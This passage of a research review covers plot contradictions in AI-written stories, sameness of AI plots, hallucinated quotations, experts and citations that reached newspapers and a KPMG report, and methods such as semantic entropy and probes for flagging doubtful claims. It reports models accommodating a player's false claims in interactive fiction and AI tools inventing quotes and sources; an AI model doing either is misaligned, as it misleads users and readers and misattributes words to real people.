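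Wan and Chen found far more contradictions than those scores suggest, using the same benchmark. When GPT-5.6 Luna wrote a 10,000-word story in one go, their checker reported 5.4 kinds of error per 10,000 words, nearly 50 times the figure for GPT-5. A newer model from the same company is very unlikely to be that much worse. Wan and Chen used a different model as the checker, changed its instructions, and took only the type of request that tends to produce the most errors. The scores are therefore useful for comparing stories that went through the same checker, but they are not reliable counts of errors.

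Human readers' findings suggest that AI-written stories may contain fewer errors than some automatic checkers report. *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026) compares human readers with an automatic judge on 36 stories. The readers confirmed five kinds of error across the set, while the judge reported eight, of which four were right. The sample is tiny, and readers miss errors too, but a writer who gets a list of plot holes from a program can expect to dismiss a fair number of them.

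Wan and Chen's study is most informative about length, because they applied one method to stories from 10,000 to 100,000 words. A checker that reads an entire novel finds a smaller share of the errors as the text gets longer. In their trials, it reported only 2.5 times as many contradictions when a story was five times as long. They therefore counted only contradictions that appeared in roughly the last 10,000 words, and checked those against everything earlier.

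They also compared two kinds of memory. One was a summary that the model rewrote after every chapter. The other was a structured record of characters, past events and unresolved plot threads, which the model updated entry by entry. With the structured record, the model also had tools for searching and correcting earlier chapters. The table shows contradictions reported per 10,000 words.

| Model and memory | 10,000 words | 20,000 words | 50,000 words | 100,000 words |
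|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, summary | 9.2 | 10.9 | 11.5 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, record | 6.4 | 8.4 | 8.9 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, summary | 6.7 | 9.0 | 9.1 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, record | 6.8 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.2 |

With summaries, the rate of contradictions rose by 29% for DeepSeek and 41% for GPT-5.6 Luna between the shortest and longest stories. With the record, the rate stayed much steadier. At 10,000 words, the record made no real difference for GPT-5.6 Luna, presumably because a summary can still hold most of what matters in a story that short. Even at a steady rate, a novel ten times as long contains about ten times as many contradictions.

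Error rates don't always rise with length, though. *ConWriter* (2026) reports that some models made fewer errors per 10,000 words in 12,000-word stories than in 3,000-word ones. Planning may help. *MUSE* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that designs the characters, the climax and each scene before it writes any prose. With models including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the system's error rate on ConStory-Bench was in the low single digits.

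Models can also introduce contradictions when they rewrite an existing story. Ahuja and colleagues asked models to shorten fairy tales and to retell them in modern settings, then ran their best checker on the results. It flagged 31% of the original tales and at least 45% of the summaries. The modern retellings used a different set of tales, and there it flagged 14% of the originals and at least 27% of the retellings. In one tale, a dragon's brothers wake him from a year-long sleep, and he then chases the prince. The model's summary left out the brothers, so the dragon gave chase while still asleep. Asking a model to shorten a script carries the same risk.

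Contradictions also become more likely when a writer keeps asking for changes. Ma, Yan and colleagues turned 100 film synopses into interactive stories, with one model narrating and another playing a character who tried to skip or undo parts of the plot. The best narrator, GPT-5.2, got through 20 turns without a conflict in 42% of the stories. Most writers are more cooperative than that player, so the researchers also tested a weaker narrator, GPT-4o-mini, with a player who followed the story. In that test, 19 of 100 stories reached the 100-turn limit without a conflict, compared with three when the player was hostile. The researchers think this is partly because models tend to accommodate the user. A player who insists "I already took the key yesterday" may get the key, even if it is still inside a locked room.

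### Why the stories come out alike

Post-training on human ratings can narrow what a model writes. Developers train a scoring program to predict which of two answers people will prefer, then adjust the model to earn higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its pretrained version. The ideal result of this trade-off is

P_new(y) ∝ P_old(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

Here y is a possible text, r(y) is its score, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The symbol ∝ means the results are rescaled to add up to 1.

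Suppose a pretrained model would end a heist story with a betrayal 40% of the time, an arrest 30% of the time and a clean escape 30% of the time. Raters slightly prefer the betrayal, so its score is 0.2 higher than the others, and β is 0.1. Training then multiplies the betrayal's weight by e², or about 7.4. After rescaling, the betrayal has a probability of 83% and the other endings about 8% each. Most writers who ask for an ending will now get the betrayal, even though raters only slightly preferred it. If raters tend to favour familiar, easy-to-follow stories, typical plots gain the most.

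This shows how ratings could cause sameness, but most experiments compare finished models with people, so they can't separate the effect of ratings from other causes. Stories could also be similar because many writers send similar requests to the same model.

In the best-known early experiment, published by Doshi and Hauser in 2024, evaluators rated stories as more creative when the writers had received story ideas from AI, but those stories were also more similar to one another.

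Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, found the same trade-off when AI did all the work. They set up chains in which one contributor planned a story, another wrote it, and others reviewed and revised it twice. The human chains produced 69 versions of stories and the AI chains 72, all from the same four prompts. To measure diversity, the researchers used software to represent each story's content as numbers, then subtracted its average similarity to other stories on the same prompt from 1. The human stories scored 0.53 and the AI stories 0.19.

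For example, given the same prompt, one human chain wrote about an AI becoming conscious and another wrote about scientists who feared that this would happen. Two AI chains given that prompt both wrote about a researcher who treats a conscious AI as compensation for the loss of his daughter. When revising, people more often dropped or transformed parts of the plot, while the AI mostly paraphrased and elaborated on what was there.

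The size of the gap may not carry over to newer models, because the study used the older GPT-4 Turbo. The study also compared one model with many people, which is bound to favour the people to some extent. But the comparison resembles actual use, since large numbers of writers share a few models.

Li, Hu and colleagues then put people into otherwise automated chains, in one role at a time. Having a person plan the story raised diversity, even though AI did all the later writing and revising, and kept creativity ratings as high as those of the all-AI stories. Human writers and reviewers made much less difference. Human revisers made the stories more varied but lowered their creativity ratings. On this evidence, a writer who wants an unusual story would do better to come up with the idea and let the model help with the draft than to ask the model for a plot and polish it afterwards.

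Varied instructions may also help. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) describes an experiment in which ten AI personas produced 300 plots. People then wrote eight-sentence stories with no AI help, the option of one plot, or the option of up to five. It concludes that drawing on different personas can reduce sameness. The experiment covered only 97 very short stories, so it is weak evidence about scripts. Li, Hu and colleagues cite other work in which collections of AI texts added new content more slowly than human ones, even after researchers changed the prompts or settings to encourage variety.

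### Is the writing worse?

The similarity of AI stories need not bother someone who reads one at a time. In an experiment by Li, Hu and colleagues, 227 people rated stories without being told which ones AI had written. They gave the AI stories an average of 5.10 out of 7 for creativity and the human stories 4.35. The raters were not experts, and the human writers were paid volunteers from an online platform who had about 20 minutes each, so the result doesn't show that AI writes better than a professional.

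Other measures give mixed results. Ahuja and colleagues cite one study in which GPT-4's stories beat human ones on psychological depth, which covers emotion, empathy and engagement, and another in which GPT-4 scored lower on linguistic creativity, measured by searching the web for word-for-word matches. These results suggest that stories can move readers even when they reuse existing phrases.

Researchers often have another model score the prose, which is cheap but doesn't distinguish well between stories. Wan and Chen used WritingBench, in which a model writes five criteria for each request and scores the story from 1 to 10. The stories that GPT-5.6 Luna wrote in one go averaged 9.2, yet the consistency checker reported about eight contradictions per 10,000 words in them. A high score for writing therefore doesn't show that the plot is consistent.

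For *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025), five professional copy-editors checked news articles and answers to questions for slop, a popular name for low-quality AI writing. They marked the words that showed any fault on a list, then met to compare their work. Most of their disagreements were about what to call a fault, not where it was. That is encouraging for an editor, who mainly needs to find the bad passage, but less so for anyone training software to recognise each fault. The texts included no fiction, where vagueness or repetition may be deliberate.

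Scriptwriters have complained about both the prose and the plots of AI writing. In the study for *Script2Screen* (2025), a paper on a tool that turns written dialogue into sound and video to help writers revise, one writer said that AI text "reads fine" but "just doesn't feel like a human wrote it". The writer also claimed to be able to tell every time, though confirming that would take a blind test. In a 2023 study by Mirowski and colleagues, people from the industry wrote screenplays with a language model and, in interviews, described problems with the logic of the plot and the behaviour of the characters.

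Ma, Yang and colleagues point to a more specific fault in which terms and explanatory habits from software engineering turn up in fiction. An abstract description then replaces something a character does or sees. An editor can cut such phrases, but the lower ratings for human revisers show that editing doesn't automatically improve a story. Those revisers were not professionals, so a skilled script editor might well do better.

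### Why flags for facts miss these faults

A fact-checking program compares a claim with evidence from outside the draft, but no outside source records whether Tom's arm is in plaster. Neither sentence about his arm is a problem on its own, so a tool that checks claims one at a time will miss the contradiction.

A tool that flags a model's uncertainty might do slightly better. Li, Guo and colleagues measured entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens:

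H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of each candidate token. Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 1 bit, and four give 2 bits. In stories by two fairly small models, passages with contradictions averaged 12% and 19% higher entropy than the text as a whole. The researchers suggest running a check when entropy is high.

That seems reasonable as a trigger, but a difference in averages doesn't mean entropy can identify the bad sentences. Uncertainty in fiction is often harmless. A model naming a new character, for example, could choose any of a hundred names, and none would be wrong. Clichés are predictable, so the model's uncertainty is low when it writes them. Uncertainty flags would therefore tend to mark the surprising lines in a script and miss the stale ones.

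A continuity checker has to compare passages with each other. *When Stories Evolve* (2026) sets out three conditions, all of which must hold before two passages count as inconsistent:

- An earlier passage states a fact or makes it unavoidable.
- The current passage does the same for a conflicting claim about the same person or thing at the same time.
- Nothing in the current passage states or clearly implies a change that reconciles them.

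Tom's waltz meets all three conditions because it takes place the morning after he appears in plaster. If the scene heading said "Six weeks later", the plaster could have come off by then.

To apply these conditions, a checker needs a record of the story. Wan and Chen's version stores each character's location, goals, relationships, knowledge, possessions and physical or emotional condition. It also lists past events and unresolved plot threads, such as a clue that nobody has followed up. *Narrative Knowledge Weaver* (2026) proposes a simpler record for film crews, a grid of characters and scenes that includes only what a viewer could see. The grid would help a continuity supervisor track Tom's plaster, but not whether the lawyer knows about the fire.

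The record can be wrong too. In one of Wan and Chen's stories, the model called a character Bishop Armitage in the opening chapter and Bishop Haldane a few chapters later. It copied the new name into its record, so every later chapter repeated the mistake. The model had tools for searching the earlier text but almost never used them. A checker should therefore compare each new entry with the text of earlier scenes as well as with its notes.

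The checker also has to record who said what. If it stores Ruth's line "That was the only copy" as a fact instead of as her claim, it will report an error when another passage contradicts the line, even if the writer planned the lie. The checker can show the writer both passages, but only the writer knows whether the conflict is intended.

A checker that reads only one script cannot tell whether it resembles other stories. A writer can roughly test for this by asking the model for the same scene ten times in separate conversations. If eight of the scenes include a dead daughter, other people using that model are probably getting the same detail.

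## How often do AI errors reach published text, and how do they spread?

Writers and editors can remove errors before publication, so a model's drafts can contain more errors than the text people read. Measuring how many errors reach readers requires checking published text, which is slow because somebody has to look up each claim. Some of the best evidence comes from a hand check of just 200 newspaper articles.

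### What a newspaper audit found

Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, collected 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between June and September 2025. They ran each one through Pangram, a commercial program that splits a text into segments, estimates how likely each segment is to be AI-written, and labels the whole text. Pangram labelled 5.2% of the articles AI-generated and about 4% a mixture of human and AI writing. Only seven of 200 flagged articles disclosed any use of AI.

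The researchers then checked 100 articles labelled AI-generated and 100 labelled human-written. They found at least one hallucinated claim in 41% of the AI-labelled articles and 5% of the human-labelled ones. They counted factual errors by people as hallucinations too. Typical errors were invented quotations, wrong statistics and wrong dates. One article gave the share of American women on Medicaid, a public health insurance programme, as 52% instead of 19%. Another, about the history of the newspaper that ran it, gave the paper's print schedule as five days a week instead of twice a week.

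With only 100 articles in each group, the true figure could plausibly be from 32% to 51% for the AI-labelled articles and from 2% to 11% for the human-labelled ones, but the gap is much too large to be due to chance.

Pangram gets some labels wrong, but this probably makes the gap look smaller than it is. Suppose that people really wrote a share m of the AI-labelled articles, and that those articles contained errors at the human rate of 5%. The error rate r among the articles that AI did write would then be

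r = (0.41 − 0.05m)/(1 − m)

Russell and colleagues report two results that help estimate m. Pangram flagged only 5 of 5,029 opinion pieces published before December 2022, and ChatGPT had been out for at most a day by then. At that false alarm rate, people wrote about 2% of the AI-labelled news articles (m), and r is about 42%. But another detector, GPTZero, classed 108 of 500 AI-labelled articles as human. If GPTZero was right about all of them, m is 21.6% and r is about 51%.

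The calculation would fail if Pangram tended to flag careless human writing, because the human articles it mislabelled would then contain more errors than most. Some of the researchers work for Pangram's maker, which benefits if its detector looks accurate.

A bigger problem is that the two groups of articles differ in more than who wrote them. Pangram found signs of AI in 9.3% of articles from newspapers with a circulation below 100,000, compared with 1.7% at larger papers. Small papers tend to have fewer staff to check articles, whether AI or a person wrote them. So although AI-labelled articles were much less reliable in the audit, it doesn't show how much of the difference AI caused.

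People still write most newspaper articles. Multiplying 5.2% by 41% suggests that about 2.1% of all the articles were AI-labelled and contained an error. The same calculation for human-labelled articles gives about 4.5%. People therefore probably still produced more of the faulty articles than AI did in summer 2025, though the samples are too small to be sure.

Fortune (2026) reports that GPTZero's makers checked the references in more than 4,000 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2025. They found hundreds of hallucinated citations in at least 53 papers, or about 1.3%, even though three or more reviewers had read each one. Some citations blended details of several real papers, which makes them harder to spot than a wholly invented title.

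### Errors in research and long drafts

Many writers use AI to research articles, even those they write themselves. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) tested this kind of research with 300 documents about attempts to ban TikTok in the United States. They put questions a reporter might ask to ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM, a Google tool that cites passages from documents the user supplies. Of the 40 answers, 12 contained at least one hallucination. The rate was 40% each for ChatGPT and Gemini, and 13% for NotebookLM.

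The tools rarely invented names or numbers. More often they described a document's purpose or audience without any basis, or presented someone's opinion as fact. If a senator called TikTok dangerous at a hearing, the answer might state that TikTok is dangerous. These are faithfulness errors, and a checker who looks up only names and dates will miss them. One person judged all the answers, which covered a single topic, so the percentages are rough.

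According to Russell and colleagues, a 2025 audit by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, found a higher figure, with accuracy issues in around 55% of AI-generated responses. But an accuracy issue isn't necessarily a hallucination, so this doesn't show that AI assistants do worse on news than on TikTok documents.

In *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation*, Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2026) studied much longer drafts, using a test that resembles writing from notes. They summarized 51 published research papers in about 460 words each. They then gave each summary to AI agents (programs that can carry out long tasks with little supervision), along with the paper's tables, figures, references and, where available, code. The agents wrote a full paper from these materials, and software compared it with the original.

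Anthropic's Claude Code contradicted the original more than ten times per paper on average, and OpenAI's Codex about three times. But Claude Code's best drafts covered the original's main points better, scoring 3.86 out of 5 against 3.59 for Codex. A draft that covers more has more chances to make errors, which may explain part of the difference in contradictions. The newest models tested were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and later ones may well do better.

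### What a "hallucination rate" measures

For newer models, the easiest figures to find are benchmark scores, but they are also easy to misread. AA-Omniscience, a test from the firm Artificial Analysis, asks difficult factual questions from a range of professional fields. It produces three main numbers:

- **Accuracy** is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
- **Hallucination rate** is the share of the remaining questions that the model answers wrongly, instead of declining or giving a partial answer.
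- **The index** is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it runs from −100 to 100.

In April 2026, Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* listed GPT-5.5 with the highest accuracy, at 57%. Its hallucination rate was 86%, according to Live in the Future's *GPT-5.5 Tops Every AI Benchmark. It Also Hallucinates More Than Any Competitor*. These can't both be shares of all the questions, because they add up to 143%. The model failed to answer 43% of the questions correctly, and 86% of those failures were wrong answers:

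0.86 × 43% ≈ 37%

So about 37% of all its answers were wrong, and it declined or only partly answered another 6%. Live in the Future divided 86 by 57 instead of 37 by 57, and reported 1.51 wrong answers for every right one. The correct figure is about 0.65.

A model with a higher hallucination rate than its rivals can still give fewer wrong answers. If a model gets 90 questions out of 100 right, gets eight wrong and declines two, its hallucination rate is 80%, because it answered wrongly on eight of the ten questions it didn't get right. A model that gets 30 right, gets 14 wrong and declines 56 has a rate of 20%, but it gives nearly twice as many wrong answers. A blogger who wants to know how many false statements to expect needs the share of all answers that are wrong.

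The share of wrong answers equals accuracy minus the index. In autumn 2026, Artificial Analysis listed Claude Fable 5.1 with the highest accuracy, 68%, and an index of 46, so 22% of its answers were wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest index, 54, and its accuracy was no higher than 68%, so at most about 14% of its answers were wrong.

This is a large improvement in a year. When Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced the test in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero, so they were wrong almost as often as they were right. The questions are deliberately hard and test what a model can recall, so the error rate should be lower for a post on a familiar subject or one based on good notes.

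### How small error rates add up

A post makes many claims, and a single false one may be enough to require a correction. If a post has n claims, each with a probability p of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is

1 − pⁿ

If a model writes a post with 30 claims, each 97% likely to be right, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.97³⁰, or about 60%. To bring that chance down to 10%, each claim would have to be about 99.65% likely to be right.

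The formula can also estimate the accuracy of individual claims from the share of articles with errors. If each article in the newspaper audit contained 30 claims, errors in 41% of the AI-labelled articles would mean that about 98.3% of all claims in AI-labelled articles were right, compared with about 99.8% in human-labelled articles. A reader could check several claims in a faulty article, find them all true and reasonably conclude that the rest were too.

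When errors cluster, the formula overestimates the share of posts that contain any. In the TikTok study, answers with at least one hallucination contained an average of 1.5 to 4, depending on the tool. The 30-claim post averages 0.9 errors. If errors came only in groups of three, that average would mean at most 30% of posts had any. But with clustering, an editor who finds one error should expect others.

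### How often people get things wrong

A fair comparison with AI needs a human error rate. The 5% from the newspaper audit is a start, but some articles labelled as human-written aren't entirely human work. Among those with a long quotation, 3.4% had one that Pangram classed as AI-written. Russell and colleagues think sources probably supplied one such quotation to a reporter who then wrote the article without AI.

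Newspaper corrections show what kinds of mistakes people make. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara, 2026) sorts 234 corrections published by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei between 2020 and 2023. The largest group, 57, were wrong names of people, places or organisations. Others were wrong dates (24) or numbers with the wrong number of digits (15), such as two tons instead of 20,000 tons. In 23 cases, the writer typed characters that sound the same as the correct ones.

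The researchers also went through 620 hallucinated answers from two AI tests. Only one contained a wrong character of that kind, a wrong number of digits, or a wrong unit. The models typically swapped one name for another of the same type, such as one former prime minister for another. An editor used to catching typing slips may therefore need to look for different mistakes in an AI draft. Corrections can't be used to calculate an error rate, though, because a newspaper prints a correction only when somebody notices a mistake and the editors agree that it is one.

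In at least one comparison, people made more false claims than AI. *Sem-Detect* (Duarte, Tufts and colleagues, 2026) compared human peer reviews of 30 papers from a 2021 conference, written before ChatGPT existed, with reviews of the same papers by several models. The human reviews averaged 0.32 false claims about the papers and the AI reviews between 0.03 and 0.17, depending on the model, although the researchers had expected the AI reviews to contain more.

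The result needs some caution because another model judged which claims were false, though the researchers' own checks mostly agreed with it. The AI reviews may also have been more superficial, with fewer specific claims to get wrong. Reviewing a paper is also easier for a model than writing a blog post from memory, because the paper contains the facts the model needs.

Human reviewers were still making false claims in 2024, according to *HalluPeer* (2026). The researchers ran a detector over 13,803 human-written reviews and checked 200 of the passages it flagged. Some were real errors, but in other cases the reviewer had only quoted an exaggerated claim from the paper under review.

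### Invented experts and a withdrawn report

Several organisations keep lists of AI errors that reached the public. One is *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026), a running list for the British trade publication Press Gazette. It includes a New York Times story that quoted the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre as saying words that actually came from an AI-generated summary of his views. Such lists can't provide an error rate, because they include only errors that somebody noticed and don't count the articles without errors. But individual cases show how errors get into print and who finds them.

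In September 2025, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group that reporters often quote, described several articles containing quotations its staff had never given. WinBuzzer, a technology news site, attributed one to EFF's Corynne McSherry and linked to an article she never wrote. The journalist reused the quotation in two more stories over the next two months. When EFF contacted him, he blamed AI tools he used for research and admitted relying on them too much, even though he edited every article by hand.

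The Arabian Post quoted an EFF expert who didn't exist. In June 2026, EFF reported five more invented experts, all from two months of articles on the site News-USA Today. The site didn't answer when EFF tried to contact it, and then published a story that quoted an invented executive director of EFF. EFF can't prove that AI produced these people, but when a draft needs an expert, a model might supply a plausible name and attach it to a real organisation.

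KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, published a report in October 2025 on how companies use AI agents to serve customers. In June 2026, GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* examined the KPMG report's 45 citations. Five pointed accurately to real sources, 28 had wrong details such as a paraphrased title, and 12 were too vague to trace.

GPTZero also compared the 33 traceable sources with the claims they were cited for. Twelve supported the claim, seven supported part of it and 14 didn't support it. One claim about AI agents at the telecoms company KPN cited a source that mentioned only human agents. Another, about AI agents at a Japanese railway, cited a 2019 press release that didn't mention AI. Some citations with wrong titles supported their claims and some with correct titles didn't, so checking a citation means reading the source as well as confirming that it exists.

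GPTZero sells a tool that looks for such citations, so it benefits from dramatic findings. But the Financial Times verified the errors, according to The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies*. UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London also disputed the report's claims about them.

It is less certain how much of the report AI wrote. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of harm involving AI, describes the extent of AI's involvement as unconfirmed. A summary labelled as AI-generated in OECD's *KPMG AI Report Plagued by AI-Generated False Citations and Case Studies* (2026) presents it as fact. The uncertainty disappeared in the summary, much as the senator's opinion did in the TikTok study.

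### How errors get copied

Newspapers have always reprinted each other's stories, mostly through news agencies. Russell and colleagues found that 16,580 of the articles they studied, about 9%, matched or closely resembled another. Pangram labelled 3.1% of the exact copies AI-generated, compared with 14.3% of the near copies. This suggests that some publishers use AI to reword existing stories, which can add new faithfulness errors to any mistakes already in them. The researchers didn't track individual errors between articles, so these figures don't measure how often mistakes were copied.

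Some sites publish cheap articles in bulk. Columbia Journalism Review describes one, Sriwijaya News, that printed made-up quotations in a story about American opinion on Israel. The story carried the byline of the broadcaster Christiane Amanpour, to whom the site attributes dozens of articles a day.

A reporter who never uses AI can still publish an AI error, because false material also reaches newsrooms by email. Press Gazette reports that public relations companies offer journalists fake experts whose comments appear to be AI-written. The freelance journalist Rosie Taylor asked for comments through a service that connects reporters with sources and got three near-identical replies at the same moment. She now insists on phoning every expert.

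The KPMG report had an advantage over content farms because people trust KPMG. According to The Decoder, GPTZero's chief executive, Edward Tian, warns that reports from major consulting firms seem so credible that both people and AI systems recycle them. He calls the errors that spread this way "secondary hallucinations". His warning is general and doesn't include a count of how often anyone repeated KPMG's claims.

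A tool that searches the web can pick up a false claim as soon as the page goes online. The claim spreads more slowly through training, but it may then be harder to remove. Models learn a claim more easily when it is repeated, so a model may learn a false claim copied across ten sites as reliably as a true one. This follows from how training works, but none of these cases traces a particular error from a published page into a later model's training.

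### How far corrections travel

EFF's complaints produced mixed results. WinBuzzer's founder apologised by email, and the Arabian Post took its article down. Two other sites, Wander and WebProNews, did not reply. WebProNews's article has since disappeared from its site, but the Internet Archive still holds a copy. Deleting a page protects new readers but doesn't alert people who have already read or copied it.

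KPMG removed its report from several websites only after it had been public for more than seven months. The Financial Times, The Decoder, Engadget (in *A report on the benefits of AI*) and others then quickly covered the errors. The story was newsworthy because a famous firm had published false claims about AI in a report promoting AI. A wrong opening time in a travel post would not get such coverage. Even in KPMG's case, people who read the original report may not have seen the news about its errors.

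Corrections can spread by copying, just as errors do. EFF lets anyone republish its posts, and Techdirt's *hallucinations* page, which collects the technology blog's stories on the subject, carries EFF's post about News-USA Today in full. These individual cases don't show what share of an error's readers later saw the correction.

How long an error stays online depends largely on whether the person affected notices it. In February 2026, the technology site Ars Technica published quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed them to a programmer, Scott Shambaugh. He recognised that he had never said them, and the editor-in-chief publicly apologised within days, according to Slashdot's *Ars Technica's AI Reporter Apologizes For Mistakenly Publishing Fake AI-Generated Quotes*. If the expert is invented, no such person exists to complain, so the error may stay online until the organisation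 named alongside the expert happens to search for its own name.

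## How can software tell which statements are likely to be wrong?

Few writers have time to look up every claim in a draft, so software that picked out the doubtful ones would save a lot of work. Some methods look for signs of uncertainty in the model that wrote the text, and others compare the text with outside sources. Take this invented sentence from a travel blog:

> The lighthouse at Gull Point was first lit in 1884, James Orme designed it, and 62% of its visitors come from abroad.

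Suppose the date is right but the designer and the 62% are wrong. The real designer was Thomas Keel, but a popular travel site credits Orme, who designed other lighthouses on that coast, and dozens of pages have copied the mistake. The model made up the 62%, since nobody has counted the foreign visitors. A good method would flag the name and the statistic but not the date.

Researchers often score these methods by AUROC, the probability that the software rates a randomly chosen wrong claim as more doubtful than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. A tool that marks passages also needs a cut-off for how doubtful a claim must be before the tool flags it. Recall is the share of wrong claims flagged at that cut-off, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct claims flagged.

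### Token probabilities

A model computes a probability for each token as it writes, so the simplest method reuses those numbers. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, turn them into a score for each word:

uncertainty = 1 − exp((log p₁ + … + log pₖ)/k)

Here p₁ to pₖ are the probabilities of the word's k tokens. If the model wrote "Orme" as two tokens with probabilities of 90% and 99%, the uncertainty is about 6%. The calculation takes almost no computing power, but it requires the token probabilities, which some companies' services don't provide.

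But a word can be improbable just because the sentence could have been worded differently. After "was first lit in", the model might give "1884" a probability of 35%, "October" 30%, "the" 20%, and other years 15% between them. "October" would lead to "October 1884" and "the" to "the autumn of 1884", so 85% of the probability leads to the same year. Yet "1884" gets an uncertainty of 65%, far more than the false name. *SPANUQ* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "born in 1879 in Ulm", an improbable string of words that states a well-established fact.

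In their tests on five open models, the average entropy of a claim's tokens had an AUROC of only 0.57 to 0.60. Entropy did better, at 0.71, in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025), which used it to find invented names, dates and citations in long answers by Llama-3.3-70B. At a 10% false alarm rate, it caught 30% of them. On one-line trivia answers, the same method scored 0.84, probably because a short answer leaves less room for rephrasing.

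### The model's own stated confidence

A tool can also ask the model to rate its confidence in a claim from 0 to 100. This takes one short extra request and works with any chatbot. In a variant called P(True), the tool asks the model whether the claim is true and uses the probability of the token "True" as the score, so it also needs access to token probabilities.

Neither stated confidence nor P(True) works well on long text. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.60 and P(True) had one of 0.51 to 0.55, where 0.50 is chance level. Qwen3-14B, their main test model, answered "True" for 93.8% of claims, so P(True) could hardly separate true claims from false ones. Such a model would very likely also answer "True" if asked about the 62% figure.

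These were fairly small models, and larger ones may assess their own answers more accurately. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) noticed that P(True) seemed to improve with model size. It averaged 0.70 in their tests on short answers.

### Agreement across repeated answers

If a model has made up a fact, it may well make up a different one next time. Farquhar and colleagues used this idea for a method that also avoids the problem with phrasing:

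1. The model answers the same question several times, usually ten.
2. Software groups the answers by meaning. Two answers go in the same group if each implies the other.
3. The software computes the entropy of the groups, called semantic entropy.

The formula is the same as for token entropy, with each group's share of the answers in place of a token's probability. (Another version weights the answers by their token probabilities, but counting them works about as well and needs only the text.)

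If the model is asked ten times when the Gull Point lighthouse was first lit, it might answer 1884 every time, in four wordings that appear four, three, two and one times. Counting each wording separately gives an entropy of 1.85 bits, but grouping the answers by meaning gives 0. If it is asked what share of visitors come from abroad, it might answer 62% three times, 40% twice, 55% twice, and three other figures once each. That gives 2.45 bits, so the method would flag the statistic but not the date. If all ten answers for the name were James Orme, the method would miss the error.

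Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.79, against 0.69 for ordinary entropy. The software sometimes groups answers incorrectly. When a model dated the launch of a television service to "1998" in one answer and "1 October 1998" in others, the software treated these as different meanings and flagged a correct answer. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (Li and Du, 2026) describes a method that lets an answer belong partly to several groups. This should lessen such mistakes, but the method is for short answers.

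Articles are harder to check because two drafts may cover different facts in a different order. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split each text into claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, generated new answers to those questions, and compared the answers. This method was better at detecting errors than two simpler methods on 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people.

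*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026), a larger comparison, had less encouraging results. It tested five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, on biographies and on descriptions of mountains, nerves, chemical elements and scientific laws. The best question-based methods had an AUROC of only 0.56 to 0.65. Very small claims make poor questions. For example, "Katherine Ryan was an actor" becomes "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?", but she is also a comedian and a writer, so the answers can differ without any of them being wrong.

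A simpler method did better. The model writes the whole text again m times, and a small program estimates how strongly each new draft implies each claim s in the original. The claim's confidence score is the average:

confidence(s) = (1/m) × Σ P(draft j implies s)

This scored between 0.67 and 0.79, and five new drafts were usually enough. A claim's score falls when a draft doesn't mention it, which can penalize minor details that are true. But versions that ignored omissions did worse in all ten combinations of model and test, which suggests that a detail found in only one draft deserves some suspicion.

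The simpler method also needs fewer requests to a language model. For a text with 25 claims, it takes six extra requests, five for the new drafts and one to split the original into claims. The question-based method takes 176, because each claim needs a question and six answers. *IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026) extends the questioning approach by combining agreement between drafts with a test of whether the model stays faithful to its own claims.

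Bouchard and colleagues also tried deleting doubtful claims automatically. Removing the lowest-scoring half of the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies raised accuracy from 72% to about 90%. Per 100 claims, that removes about 23 of the 28 wrong ones, but also about 27 of the 72 right ones. The scores are better for ranking claims than as literal probabilities, since most were poorly calibrated.

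### Probes that read a model's internal states

Repeating a whole draft is slow, and the model's internal numbers may already hold much of the same information. As a model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. A probe is a small program trained to estimate from hidden states whether a passage is wrong. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability.

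Obeso and colleagues trained such probes on thousands of long answers. Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web for the names, dates and citations in these answers and labelled each one as supported or not. On Llama-3.3-70B, the simplest probe had an AUROC of 0.87, and a stronger version, which also adjusts the model slightly, reached 0.90. At a 10% false alarm rate, the stronger version caught 72% of the invented details, compared with 39% for semantic entropy. The labels were imperfect. When the researchers planted known errors in Wikipedia passages, the labelling process found 81% of them and wrongly marked 16% of the unchanged details.

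These probes test for invented details, so they can miss a false connection between real ones. For example, James Orme and the lighthouse are both real, but the connection between them is false.

SpanUQ, the probe that Zhang and colleagues published in July 2026, scores whole claims instead. It learns from disagreement between repeated answers:

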